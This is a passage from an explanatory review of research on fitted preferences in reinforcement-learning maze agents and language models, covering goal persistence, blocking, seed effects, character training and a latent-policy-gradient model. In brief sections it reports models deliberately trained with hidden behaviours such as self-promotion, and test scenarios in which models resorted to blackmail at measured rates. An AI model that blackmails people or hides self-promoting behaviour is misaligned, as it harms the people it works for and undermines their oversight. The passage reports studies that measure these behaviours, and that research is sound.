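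The ladder results also do not show coherence rising with scale. GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the full GPT-5.4 both with and without reasoning, and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B scored 60.0%, slightly above the full GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that distillation, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, may make preferences more coherent, but they did not test this. Their results do not rule out the trend that Mazeika and colleagues found, since larger models could become more decisive about widely separated outcomes without ordering close ones any better.

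## How training shapes the fitted preferences

Because fitted scores predict most of a maze agent's unseen choices, researchers can compare the scores of differently trained agents to find out what the training changed. Brown and Young did this for the 108 agents they trained without distractors, 12 on a single goal object and 96 on two goals in succession. When an agent had trained on two goals, its scores depended on the earlier goal as well as the last one, and on whether the two goals shared a feature.

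### Averaging over objects

Brown and Young measure how strongly an agent favours a feature by averaging the Elo scores of every object that has it. An agent's score for red is the average over six red objects, one of each shape, and its score for crosses is the average over four crosses, one of each colour. The null option's score stays at zero, so a negative score for red means the agent typically reaches a red object less often than it reaches nothing.

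Each average also picks up the other features of the objects in it. Suppose one agent adds 300 points for red and 300 for a cross, while another gives the red cross 600 points and every other object zero:

| Feature | Agent that adds points for red and for crosses | Agent that seeks only red crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 350 | 100 |
| Cross | 375 | 150 |
| Blue | 50 | 0 |
| Ring | 75 | 0 |

The additive agent values colour and shape equally, but its average for crosses is higher than its average for red because the 600-point red cross is one of four crosses but one of six red objects. It also has positive averages for blue and for rings, although neither feature affects its choices. For the agent that seeks only red crosses, the average for crosses is 1.5 times the average for red. Adding up feature scores describes Brown and Young's agents fairly well, so the distortion is probably modest,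 but a small lead of shape over colour would be weak evidence that they value shape more.

### Strong crosses, weak black

Brown and Young averaged each feature's score over the single-goal agents whose goal had that feature. Of these 12 agents, four had a goal of each colour and three had a goal of each shape. Shape usually outweighed colour. Crosses had the highest average of any feature, and black had the lowest.

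There were exceptions. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but the agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red and favoured diamonds only weakly. Brown and Young's method for predicting scores, fitted to all 298 agents, gives each feature a strength that sets how readily training on it raises its score. The strengths are 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for both plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. So red and blue are stronger than diamond but weaker than the other three shapes.

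Brown and Young link the stronger preference for shape to earlier findings that convolutional networks tend to classify images by shape. This cannot be the whole explanation, because most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's convolutional agents favoured colour, taking the yellow gem over the red line even though the shapes were clearly visible. Which feature agents prefer seems to depend on the particular colours and shapes, and perhaps on details of the network.

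The simpler explanation for black's low score is that the walls are also black. About a fifth of the cells are walls, so a typical maze with a black goal has around a dozen other black cells. An agent that headed for anything black would keep running into walls, and the agents trained on black goals learnt to go by shape instead. The low score therefore reflects the maze design and is little evidence about dark colours in general. If the walls were red, red would probably be the weak colour.

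Training on one feature also changed the scores of others, an effect that Brown and Young call feature confusion. In their fitted model, training on diamonds raises the score of circles, and training on rings raises the score of hollow diamonds. The shapes in each pair look alike at low resolution, since diamonds and circles are both filled in and rings and hollow diamonds are both outlines. Training on crosses lowers the scores of all the other shapes, most of all rings. The reason is less clear, because the single-goal mazes without distractors contain no ring for the agent to learn to avoid.

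### Earlier goals persist

One of the two-goal agents learnt to reach a blue diamond in the first stage of training and a red cross in the second. After the second stage it favoured crosses but still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, unlike an agent trained only on the red cross.

To check that this was typical, Brown and Young took features that appeared only in an agent's first goal and compared their scores with those of agents whose training differed only in that feature. For an agent trained on a blue cross and then a red diamond, the comparison agents would have started with a red or a black cross instead. If the preference persists, the score for blue should be much higher in the agent that started with blue. They found this pattern for first-goal features in general, whether or not the two goals shared some other feature.

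The preference's persistence is less surprising given that the second stage never penalises it. An agent learning to reach red crosses in mazes without distractors never encounters a blue diamond, so a tendency to head for blue diamonds does not reduce its reward. The preference survived 3 million steps of training on something else, but the experiment did not test whether it would survive training that penalised it.

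Persistence also helps explain another of Brown and Young's findings, that agents trained on more varied features pursue more objects. Most feature scores were negative on average, but less so for agents with longer and more varied training. For an agent trained only on a red cross, 9 of the 24 test objects have a familiar colour or shape. Adding a red diamond to its training raises this to 12, and adding a blue diamond instead raises it to 16. If the agent keeps its old preferences and applies them to any object with the right colour or shape, it will pursue more objects without having acquired a general tendency to explore.

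### A red diamond, then a red cross

The results are different when the second goal shares a feature with the first. Brown and Young illustrate this with three agents: one trained only on a red diamond, one only on a red cross, and one on the red diamond and then the red cross.

After the first stage, the red-diamond agent strongly favours red. When its goal changes to a red cross, this preference already takes it to the right object, so it earns the reward without having to learn anything about crosses. PPO changes a policy most when actions turn out better or worse than expected, and here few of them do. The second stage mainly strengthens the preference for red. At the end, the agent values crosses far less than the agent trained only on the red cross, even though both agents trained for 3 million steps to reach that same object.

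The two agents would be hard to tell apart in a maze containing one red cross. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, the agent trained only on the red cross should usually take the blue cross. The agent that started with the red diamond should be much less likely to do so.

Learning curves are consistent with this account. Many of the two-goal agents did worse when the goal changed and then quickly recovered. Some showed no drop, and Brown and Young point out that in these cases the new goal had a feature the agent already pursued. Such an agent had learnt less than usual about the new goal, but a developer who saw only the rewards might conclude that it had learnt the goal unusually fast.

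In the three-agent comparison, the two-goal agent had twice as much training, so the agent trained on the blue diamond and then the red cross is a better control. It had the same number of steps and the same second goal, and differed only in the colour of its first goal, yet it did come to value crosses. Brown and Young made the same kind of comparison across all the two-goal agents and found that a feature in both goals scored much higher than it would have if it had appeared only in the second. The new feature in the second goal scored much lower than it would have if the goals had shared nothing.

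Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". If a rat has learnt that a light predicts food, it will learn little about a tone that later accompanies the light, because the light already predicts the food. Brown and Young note that their model closely resembles the Rescorla–Wagner model, a 1972 theory of conditioning that predicts blocking.

If an existing preference hinders a new one, the order of the training stages should matter when the goals share a feature. Brown and Young tested this by comparing pipelines with the same stages in opposite orders, such as red diamond then red cross, and the reverse. When the goals shared a feature, agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. Reversing the order made no strong difference when the goals had no feature in common.

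The evidence about the order of the training stages is thinner than the rest. Brown and Young never used blue as a second goal, so only 28 pairs of pipelines can be reversed, and 16 of these have a shared feature. Only six of the 16 pair a cross with another shape of the same colour. The effect of order is also small relative to the overall variation between agents. When Brown and Young removed order from their predictive model, its predictions became only slightly worse.

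### One seed per agent

Brown and Young trained each agent with a single random seed, so they cannot directly separate the effect of a training pipeline from chance. They argue that the symmetries among the many permutations of pipelines serve a similar purpose to repeated seeds.

This is a reasonable defence of the broad averages. Red and blue each occupy one colour channel, so an agent trained on a blue ring is nearly a repeat of one trained on a red ring, and the two colours had similar strengths. The comparisons for persistence involve dozens of agents, so individual quirks should largely cancel out. Brown and Young can also predict an agent's choices from its pipeline far better than chance, which would be impossible if seeds determined most of its preferences.

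The defence is weaker for individual shapes, because no symmetry turns a cross into a diamond and only three single-goal agents trained on each shape. It doesn't apply to the case studies. The 96 two-goal agents are also not independent, because Brown and Young made them by further training copies of the 12 single-goal agents. If the red-diamond agent came to favour red by chance, all eight agents copied from it began their second stage with the same preference. Standard errors that treat these agents as independent will be too small.

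Ramanauskas and Şimşek show that the random seed used in training can change which goal an agent prefers. They trained over 1,000 maze agents in batches, varying only the seed within each batch. In one batch, 100 agents learnt to reach a yellow line on a black background. Given a choice between a red line and a green line, roughly as many agents preferred red as green, and many had no strong preference.

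Brown and Young's single-channel colours avoid the ambiguity of yellow, but results from another batch of agents suggest that the random seed still matters. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background and then offered them a yellow line and a red gem. They expected consistent behaviour because only one channel could have guided the training, but about half the agents pursued the line and half the gem, and the researchers could not explain why. Anyone who had trained just one of these agents would have been about as likely to report a preference for shape as for colour. Even three of these agents, chosen at random, would all agree about a quarter of the time.

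Odd preferences are harder to detect when they are rarer. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, exactly one competently pursued a white gem rather than a yellow line. An agent from another batch had learnt to reach a red line, but when given a blue line and a green line, it competently pursued the blue one. A type of agent that occurs once in 512 training runs would have a 44% chance of appearing among 298 agents. In Brown and Young's experiment, it would be the only agent with its pipeline, so its odd preferences would look like an effect of the training.

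However, the random seed affects some choices more than others. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents, for example, preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Brown and Young found that old preferences persist and new ones are weak. These effects are large and appear across many pipelines, so they are unlikely to be due to the seed. The exact ranking of the shapes is less certain. Training ten agents on each of a few pipelines would show how much of the variation is due to chance.

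All these agents also had the same network design and were trained with the same algorithm in the same kind of maze. Brown and Young suggest that much longer training might make feature strength and earlier preferences less important.

### Language models before and after training

Developers also train language models in stages, so researchers can fit scores before and after a stage and compare them. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for training that gives a model a particular character. They wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters. A teacher model then answered prompts in character, and the training pushed three small open models towards these answers and away from their own ordinary ones. In the last stage, the models trained on their descriptions of themselves and their conversations with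 themselves.

To measure the effect, Maiya and colleagues gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered a real user's request, and a second language model judged which trait the answer showed. From 25,000 such judgements they computed Elo scores for about 150 traits. The scores therefore depend on the model's behaviour rather than its descriptions of itself.

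Before training, the three models had different preferences. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B was more methodical and formal, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B was more colloquial, and the highest-scoring trait for Google's Gemma 3 4B was "anxious". After training on a constitution for a "loving" character, the average rank correlation between the models rose from 0.44 to 0.87, and each model's scores were more widely spread.

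The training also lowered the scores of traits opposed to the intended character, although the constitutions described only desired behaviour. For instance, a "loving" model became less arrogant. Similarly, training an agent on crosses lowers its score for rings. Part of the drop occurs because Elo scores are purely relative without a null option, so some traits must fall if others rise. If ten traits each gained 300 points, the other 140 would lose an average of about 21 points. But opposed traits were among those that fell furthest, which is evidence of a real effect.

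In the mazes, agents kept their old preferences when they learnt a new goal, whereas character training made the preferences of three different models converge. This may be because Maiya and colleagues used each model's ordinary answers as examples of what to avoid, while a maze agent's second stage of training gave it no reason to drop its first goal. The convergence may also be partly an artefact of using the same model, GLM 4.5 Air, as both teacher and judge, since it may have been recognising its own way of playing each character. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge the risk of circularity and recommend human raters and other judges.

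Trait scores can spread more widely without the models' preferences becoming stronger in general. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from June 2026, reports tests of models that researchers had deliberately trained to behave unusually, including the models of Maiya and colleagues. It fitted scores by the method of Mazeika and colleagues. Decisiveness, the same 0-to-1 measure of preference strength that Nutter and colleagues used, fell in almost every model. Both findings could hold if character training strengthens preferences between the traits it targets while weakening preferences between unrelated things.

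Some readers of the note doubted that the models were as damaged as its title suggests. A developer of AuditBench, another collection of models in the test, replied that an unusual training format probably explained why its Qwen models failed. Nutter and colleagues later retrained models with four of AuditBench's hidden behaviours, such as self-promotion. They found that decisiveness fell even more in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B than in Qwen3-14B, which a problem specific to Qwen cannot explain.

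### When the training happens

Nutter and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the damage depends on when the new training takes place. Their models learnt each behaviour from invented documents about an AI system that already had it. The usual method is to train the finished model on these documents. In their alternative, which they call grafting, they train the base model, an earlier version that has not yet learnt to follow instructions, and then add the resulting weight changes to the finished model. To measure decisiveness, they asked each model for 12,500 comparisons among 500 items and fitted Thurstone's model with equal variances.

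| Model | Before | Finished model trained on the documents | Change grafted from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.653 | 0.334 | 0.445 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.848 | 0.416 | 0.733 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.677 | 0.568 | 0.634 |

The post-training figures for Qwen and Llama are averages over four behaviours, while those for DeepSeek come from one behaviour and one training run. Grafting preserved more decisiveness in all three models. In Llama, however, it also produced the intended behaviour less strongly, so some of the advantage may come from a weaker intervention.

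A further experiment used OLMo-3-32B, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training. Nutter and colleagues trained several of these versions on the same documents and added each resulting change to the final instruction-following model. Changes learnt after instruction training had begun reduced decisiveness from the unmodified model's 0.613 to between 0.319 and 0.442. With the change learnt before instruction training, decisiveness was slightly higher, at 0.634.

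These results concern the strength of preferences, not their content. A model's decisiveness and its ranking of the 500 items can each change without the other. Lower decisiveness also may not mean weaker preferences. Nutter and colleagues randomised the order of the two items but did not correct for order effects, so a stronger tendency to answer "A" would also lower measured decisiveness.

Their closest counterpart to reversing the stages of a maze agent's training is an experiment in which they did the instruction training themselves. One version of Qwen3-14B trained on documents about animal welfare and then on instructions, and another trained on instructions first. A third, for comparison, never trained on the documents. A judge scored how strongly each version expressed concern for animals, on a scale from 0 to 100:

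| Training | Concern for animals | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 29 | 0.18 |
| Documents, then instructions | 46 | 0.16 |
| Instructions, then documents | 66 | 0.11 |

The documents had more effect when they came last, whereas a maze agent's preference for crosses was weaker when the cross came second. These results are only loosely comparable, because the maze result appeared only when two goals shared a feature, and documents about animals have no such obvious overlap with general instructions. The instruction training was also much lighter than a commercial developer's. Even the version without documents had a decisiveness of only 0.18, meaning it chose the favoured item 59% of the time, which leaves little room to measure a decline.

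A language model's early training can lose much of its effect during later training. Nutter and colleagues examined a 120-billion-parameter model that another group had trained on documents describing good values before teaching it to follow instructions. After the document training, the model never resorted to blackmail in a standard test scenario, while a control model trained without the documents did so 19% of the time. After instruction training, the rates were 31.5% for the document-trained model and 37% for the control, a gap that could be due to chance with 400 trials per model. After reinforcement learning, they were 32.5% and 45%, a gap too wide for chance to explain easily, so the documents still made some difference.

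## Predicting preferences from the training pipeline

Nutter and colleagues had to run a training stage and measure the result to learn how it affected a model's preferences. Brown and Young tried to predict the result for their maze agents. Their method, latent policy gradients, takes a training pipeline such as "red diamond, then red cross" and computes a score for each of the 24 test objects, without using the agent's choices or running any mazes. It simulates training with ten numbers in place of the 4.8 million parameters in the agent's network.

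### Simulating a training stage

The ten numbers are latent variables, written together as *w*. A 10 by 10 table called the saliency matrix, *S*, turns them into ten feature scores, one for each colour and shape:

feature scores = *S w*

An object's score is the score of its colour plus the score of its shape. The simulation then works as follows:

1. Set all ten latent variables to the same starting value.
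2. Compute the score *s* of the first stage's goal object.
3. Compute the probability *p* that the agent reaches the goal rather than nothing, which is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)).
4. Change *w* in the direction that most steeply raises the objective *J* = *p* + τ*h*(*p*).
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been 100 changes, then start the next stage from the *w* that the last one produced.

The first part of the objective, *p*, is the expected reward, since reaching the goal earns 1. Policy gradient methods such as PPO also train a network by gradient ascent on the expected reward, which explains the method's name. The second part is the entropy, *h*(*p*) = −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). It is highest when *p* is 50% and falls to zero when the outcome is certain, so it stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect. A larger τ gives a less reliable agent.

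After the last stage, *S* converts *w* into feature scores, and the softmax predicts how often the agent will reach each object, or neither, in each of the 276 pairs.

### Fitting the shared numbers

All 298 agents share the same *S*, τ and starting value. Brown and Young set the entries of *S* below the diagonal to zero, which leaves 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 entries. With τ and the starting value, that makes 57 numbers to fit.

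An outer loop fits the 57 parameters. It starts with ones on the diagonal of *S* and zeros elsewhere in the matrix, a τ of 1 and a starting value of 0. It then processes 64 data points at a time, each consisting of one agent's results for one pair of objects. For each point, it simulates the agent's whole pipeline, predicts the three outcomes and computes the loss, which is the KL divergence from the observed frequencies. Every step of the simulation is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss and adjust them all to reduce it.

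The 298 agents provide 276 data points each, or 82,248 in total, and one pass through them was enough. All 276 points from an agent depend on a single training run, so the effective sample size for learning how pipelines shape preferences is closer to 298.

The fit gave a τ of 0.698 and a starting value of −0.372. Brown and Young also varied the number of latent variables from 1 to 32. The loss fell up to eight variables and then levelled off, so ten is slightly more than the data require.

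### Where a stage ends

The direction of each change in *w* is the gradient of *J*, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

- d*J*/d*p* = 1 + τ ln((1 − *p*)/*p*). The log-odds of *p* are *s*, so this equals 1 − τ*s*.
- d*p*/d*s* = *p*(1 − *p*).
- d*s*/d*w* = *S*ᵀφ, where φ is a list of ten zeros and ones that marks the goal's colour and shape.

Multiplying them gives:

gradient = (1 − τ*s*) × *p*(1 − *p*) × *S*ᵀφ

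The middle factor is never zero, so the simulation stops changing only when τ*s* = 1, which puts the goal's score at 1/τ. With the fitted τ, the score settles at 1.43, and the agent reaches a lone goal 81% of the time. This percentage is the same for every goal, including both a conspicuous red cross and a black diamond among black walls.

A hundred changes should be plenty. If each one adds the whole gradient, as in the published algorithm, the score of a red cross gets within 0.01 of the value it settles at after about five changes.

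The gradient always points along *S*ᵀφ, so a stage moves *w* along a straight line, and its final position follows from how far the goal's score has to rise:

new *w* = old *w* + (1/τ − old *s*) × *S*ᵀφ / (φᵀ*SS*ᵀφ)

Multiplying by *S* turns this into a rule for scores. Define the overlap of two objects as the sum of the four entries of *SS*ᵀ that pair a feature of one with a feature of the other. Then training on a goal changes the score of any object by:

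change = (1/τ − goal's old score) × overlap(object, goal) / overlap(goal, goal)

*S* appears twice because it affects both how much a latent variable matters and how fast it changes. If *S* simply multiplied red's latent variable by 2, each unit of that variable would add 2 to red's score and the gradient would be twice as steep, so red's score would grow four times as fast. The diagonal entries of *SS*ᵀ are therefore the features' learning rates, such as 8.9 for cross. The other entries show how training on one feature affects another.

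### From red crosses to blue ones

The part of the fitted *SS*ᵀ that covers red, blue, cross and plus is enough to work through an example:

| | Red | Blue | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 4.516 | −0.477 | −0.414 | 0.587 |
| Blue | −0.477 | 4.838 | −0.125 | 0.437 |
| Cross | −0.414 | −0.125 | 8.882 | −1.025 |
| Plus | 0.587 | 0.437 | −1.025 | 6.115 |

Suppose an agent trains on a red cross. The overlaps are:

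- red cross with itself: 4.516 + 8.882 − 2 × 0.414 = 12.570
- red cross with blue cross: −0.477 − 0.125 − 0.414 + 8.882 = 7.866
- red cross with red plus: 4.516 + 0.587 − 0.414 − 1.025 = 3.664

If *w* starts at zero, every object initially scores 0. After training, the blue cross scores 1.43 × 7.866/12.570 = 0.90 and the red plus scores 1.43 × 3.664/12.570 = 0.42. In a maze with both, the softmax predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross 49% of the time, the red plus 31% and neither 20%.

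The fitted model uses a starting value of −0.372 rather than zero, which only keeps the arithmetic simple. With the fitted value, the red cross begins at −1.38, the blue cross at −1.19 and the red plus at −1.84. The same training then raises the blue cross to 0.57 and the red plus only to −1.02. The model now predicts that the agent will reach the blue cross in 57% of episodes, the red plus in 12% and neither in almost a third.

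The low start matters most for unfamiliar objects. After training on a red cross, the version that starts from zero predicts a 48% chance that the agent reaches a lone green circle. The fitted version predicts 13%, which is more consistent with the mostly negative scores that Brown and Young observed.

The starting scores of individual features are less reliable. Red begins at −1.11 and cross at −0.27, but this difference is a by-product of the entries in *S*. Brown and Young made *S* triangular because rotating the latent variables would otherwise give many equivalent matrices. These matrices are exactly equivalent only when *w* starts at zero. With any other shared starting value, the triangular form restricts which starting scores are possible, and the restriction depends on the order in which the features are listed.

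A distractor, such as a red plus that earns nothing, changes the direction of training because the gradient also lowers the distractor's score. In the first update from a zero start, cross then gains about six times as much as red, compared with about twice as much without a distractor. The simulated agent learns that red is a poor predictor of reward. The goal's success rate still settles at 81%, now measured against the distractor and the null option together.

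### Two goals in either order

Suppose the agent trains on a red cross and then on a red plus, again starting from zero. The first stage has already brought the red plus to 0.42, so the second adds only 1.02. The overlap of the red plus with itself is 11.805, and its overlap with the blue cross is −1.479. The blue cross therefore loses 1.02 × 1.479/11.805 = 0.13 and ends at 0.77.

In the reverse order, training on the red plus lowers the blue cross to −0.18 and raises the red cross to 0.44. The second stage has to raise the red cross by 0.99, which also raises the blue cross by 0.99 × 7.866/12.570 = 0.62, to 0.44.

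| Training | Final score of blue cross, starting from zero | With the fitted start |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 0.77 | 0.26 |
| Red plus, then red cross | 0.44 | −0.47 |

The model thus reproduces the direction of the order effect in Brown and Young's agents, which often valued crosses less when the cross came second and the goals shared a feature.

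It also reproduces how earlier goals persist. A blue diamond and a red cross have a small overlap of −1.042. An agent trained on the blue diamond and then the red cross keeps a score of 1.30 for the blue diamond, barely below the 1.43 it had after the first stage.

### Each stage as a projection

Geometrically, the ten latent variables are the coordinates of a point, *w*. The points at which the goal's score is 1/τ form a flat surface, and a training stage projects *w* onto it, which means moving *w* to the nearest point on the surface. A second stage projects the result onto another surface, which usually takes it off the first.

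The same formula had already appeared in research on continual learning, which studies systems that learn one task after another. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) studies a linear model that trains to convergence on each task before moving to the next. When a task has a single example, the model's update is identical to Brown and Young's, with *S*ᵀφ as the example and 1/τ as the correct answer.

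They proved that training on a second task leaves performance on the first intact for every set of correct answers only if the tasks are perfectly aligned or at right angles. When each task has one example, the angle depends on the overlaps. The blue diamond and the red cross are at 96 degrees, close to a right angle, so the second goal barely affects the first. The red cross and the red plus are at 72 degrees and interfere more.

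Evron and colleagues define "forgetting" as any departure from the correct answer, so it can include an agent becoming more likely to reach its old goal. For example, after an agent has trained on a red cross and then a red plus, the simulated score of the red cross is 1.75, above its resting point of 1.43, because the second stage strengthened red.

Their results also predict what happens in longer pipelines. If two tasks alternate, the model approaches a solution that fits both, and the order of the first two stages matters less and less. In the example that started from zero, the blue cross ends at 0.77 or 0.44 after two stages, depending on the order. A third stage that returns to the first goal changes these figures to 0.57 and 0.47, and both approach 0.54 if the alternation continues. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) notes that earlier mathematical and experimental work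 had found that forgetting decreases when tasks recur in a cycle or in random order. Brown and Young trained no agent for more than two stages, so this prediction is untested for maze agents.

### How well the predictions fit

Brown and Young compared their model with four alternatives. One ignores the order of the stages. Another, the quadratic model, adds terms for combinations of features but keeps *S* diagonal, so features do not affect one another's learning. A third also keeps *S* diagonal but has no combination terms. The last uses only the final stage of training.

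They tested each model in three ways. In the first, they fitted it to three quarters of the pipelines and predicted the rest, repeating this four times. In the second, they fitted it to one-stage agents and predicted two-stage agents. In the third, they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted those trained with them. The figures are average KL divergences, so lower is better.

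| Model | Numbers fitted | Held-out pipelines | One stage to two | No distractors to distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 57 | 0.1532 | 0.1851 | 0.1535 |
| Ignoring order | 57 | 0.1554 | 0.2018 | 0.1577 |
| Quadratic | 67 | 0.1637 | 0.2009 | 0.1653 |
| Diagonal *S* | 12 | 0.1786 | 0.2069 | 0.1762 |
| Last stage only | 57 | 0.2073 | 0.2644 | 0.1900 |
| Equal probability for each outcome | 0 | 0.3679 | 0.3776 | 0.3656 |

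The full model cuts the loss by 58% compared with guessing, both on held-out pipelines and on agents trained with distractors. When fitted only to one-stage agents, it cuts the loss on two-stage agents by 51%. The loss on held-out pipelines is only 0.0019 higher than when the model is fitted to all the data, which suggests little overfitting. When fitted to all the data, the model uses 57 numbers and achieves 89% of the improvement over guessing that is possible with a separate set of feature scores for every agent.

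Held-out agents are not entirely new, however. When Brown and Young hold out a two-stage agent trained without distractors, the fit usually still includes other copies of the same one-stage agent, with the same chance quirks. The model has too few shared numbers to memorise many of these quirks, but holding out whole families of agents would be a stricter test.

The diagonal version of the model achieves 88% of the full model's improvement over guessing on held-out pipelines. It has 12 parameters: a learning rate for each feature, a τ and a starting value. The full model adds 45 parameters that let features affect one another, and these account for the remaining 12%.

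The quadratic model beat the diagonal model, which differs from it only in lacking combination terms, so the quadratic model's poorer result does not show that combinations of features are unimportant. Brown and Young kept the quadratic model's *S* diagonal to limit the number of parameters, so they did not test combinations and cross-feature effects together.

Brown and Young emphasise a directional accuracy of 87.7% for predicting which of two objects an agent will reach more often, based on the full three-way results. When they leave out the null option and rescale the other two rates, accuracy falls to 79.0%. Rescaling cannot change which object is ahead, so the two figures must differ because they exclude different near-ties. The 87.7% figure excludes more pairs in which the agent seldom reached either object, and these seem to be harder to predict. Scores fitted to an agent's own choices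 achieved 89.7% on held-out pairs, and 79.0% is the better figure to compare with that.

The predicted scores also correlate with the Elo scores fitted to each agent, with a rank correlation of 0.79 across all 7,152 combinations of agent and object. They explain about two thirds of the variation. The rest could come from the random seed, interactions between features, or faults in the simulation of training. These contributions are hard to separate because each pipeline was run with only one seed.

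### How much the order explains

Using only the last stage raises the loss on held-out pipelines from 0.1532 to 0.2073, so earlier training clearly matters. The evidence that its order matters is much weaker. Ignoring order raises the loss by only 0.0022, which is about 1% of the model's improvement over guessing and smaller than the standard error of either loss (0.0031 and 0.0028). Both models were tested on the same held-out pipelines, so the estimate of the difference could be more precise than these errors suggest.

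Small order effects should have little influence on the average, because many agents trained in only one stage and order had no strong effect on agents whose two goals shared no feature. Brown and Young accept that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation in preferences, but add that their model may not yet capture the effect fully.

The test on two-stage agents is more favourable to the model. For a pipeline with only one stage, the version that ignores order is the same as the full model, so both should produce the same 57 numbers. They differ only in how they combine two stages, where the full model does better by 0.0167. But when two-stage agents are included in the fit, *S* can adjust to compensate, and most of the advantage disappears.

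So a model can predict these agents' choices nearly as well without representing order. This makes the full model's good overall fit poor evidence that it has the order effects right, even though it predicts their direction for the red cross and the red plus. A more informative test would compare the predicted and observed differences in scores for each pair of pipelines with the same goals in opposite orders. Only 16 such pairs share a feature, so more pipelines, or more seeds for these, would help.

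### A theory of animal learning

The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which Brown and Young's method resembles, describes how animals learn that a cue predicts an outcome, such as food. *How common is a common error term?* gives the formula as:

Δ*V* = α × β × (λ − Σ*V*)

*V* is the strength of the association between one cue and the outcome, and λ is the maximum strength the outcome can support. Σ*V* is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, so the bracket measures how surprising the outcome is. The learning rates α and β depend on the cue and the outcome, respectively.

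Brown and Young's gradient can be rearranged to match:

gradient = τ*p*(1 − *p*) × (1/τ − *s*) × *S*ᵀφ

The goal's features take the place of cues, their scores replace the associative strengths, 1/τ replaces λ, and the diagonal entries of *SS*ᵀ correspond to α. The correspondence is inexact because the learning rate shrinks as *p* approaches 0 or 1, and because the off-diagonal entries of *SS*ᵀ let training on one feature change the score of a feature that is absent.

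The theory arose from experiments in the late 1960s that simple pairing could not explain. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, describe two effects that the psychologist Leon Kamin studied. In blocking, an existing association hinders a new one. In overshadowing, animals learn little about a faint cue when it appears with a more conspicuous one, even if both are new. Kamin's intuition was that animals learn about events only to the extent that they are surprising.

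Both effects appear when the maze model simulates training from a zero start:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.80 | 0.63 | −0.20 |
| Red cross | 0.47 | −0.05 | 0.97 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

Red gains less of the available score when paired with a cross than with a diamond, because the cross has a higher learning rate and gains more of it. This effect, called overshadowing, is consistent with how the agents behaved. The agent trained on a red diamond mostly sought red, while the one trained on a red cross mostly sought crosses.

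The last row shows blocking. After training on the red diamond, the red cross already scores 0.60, so there is less to learn, and cross ends at 0.36 instead of 0.97. Blocking accounts for about two thirds of this shortfall. The rest arises because training on a red diamond lowers the score of crosses in the fitted *SS*ᵀ.

The resemblance also suggests where the maze model may go wrong. Because learning depends on the difference between λ and the current prediction, an association can weaken even when the outcome still follows. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, describes an experiment in which the psychologist Robert Rescorla trained two cues separately, then presented them together and followed them with the usual reward. The animals later responded less to each cue because the combined prediction had been too high.

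The maze model implies something similar. After training on a red cross and then a red plus, the red cross scores 1.75, so a third stage on red crosses would lower its score to 1.43. The agent would reach red crosses less often after being rewarded for reaching them. This makes sense for an animal predicting how much food it will get, but it is less plausible for a maze agent, which still earns more reward by reaching the cross.

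Other findings contradict the Rescorla–Wagner model itself. In backward blocking, an animal first learns that a light and a tone together predict an outcome, and then that the light alone predicts it. Its response to the tone falls, although the tone was absent from the second stage. Gershman explains this with a Kalman filter, a method that tracks how uncertain each estimate is and how the errors in different estimates are related. After the first stage, the learner knows what the light and tone predict together, but not how much each contributes. Evidence that the light is a strong predictor then implies that the tone is a weak one.

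Brown and Young's projection is a special case of this filter. It uses *SS*ᵀ as the table of uncertainties, assumes that rewards contain no noise and never updates the table. If the table were updated after each stage, the blue cross in the earlier example would end at 0.54, whether the red cross or the red plus came first. Training on both goals at once would give the same score, so the small difference in loss between the ordered and unordered models also means that the maze data barely distinguish a learner with a fixed *SS*ᵀ from one that updates it.

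### Goals without colours and shapes

The method relies on a list of features that training goals and test options share. Brown and Young acknowledge that the additive form suits their coloured shapes and may fail for goals that do not divide as neatly into features. They say their framework could accommodate other forms, but they have not tried any.

*Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* describes an alternative from psychology, John Pearce's theory that whole patterns of cues, rather than separate cues, become associated with outcomes. What an animal has learnt about one pattern also affects what it expects from others. Separate scores for red and for crosses cannot describe an agent that seeks only red crosses, but Pearce's theory would do so easily.

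Such a version would need only the overlaps between options, since the rule for scores uses nothing else from a zero start. The overlaps need not come from colours and shapes. In principle, one could fit an overlap for every pair of options directly. For 24 objects, that means 300 numbers, counting each object's overlap with itself. For Mazeika and colleagues' 500 described outcomes, it means 125,250, far too many to fit without some rule that computes the overlap of, say, a kayak and a horse from their descriptions. A language model's internal representations of the outcomes might supply such a rule, but it would have to predict how training on one outcome affects choices about another, which is not the same as measuring how similar their meanings are.

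A training stage would also need a description in the same terms. Each stage in the mazes has one goal, but a language model trains on thousands of documents or answers, few of which state a goal for the model.

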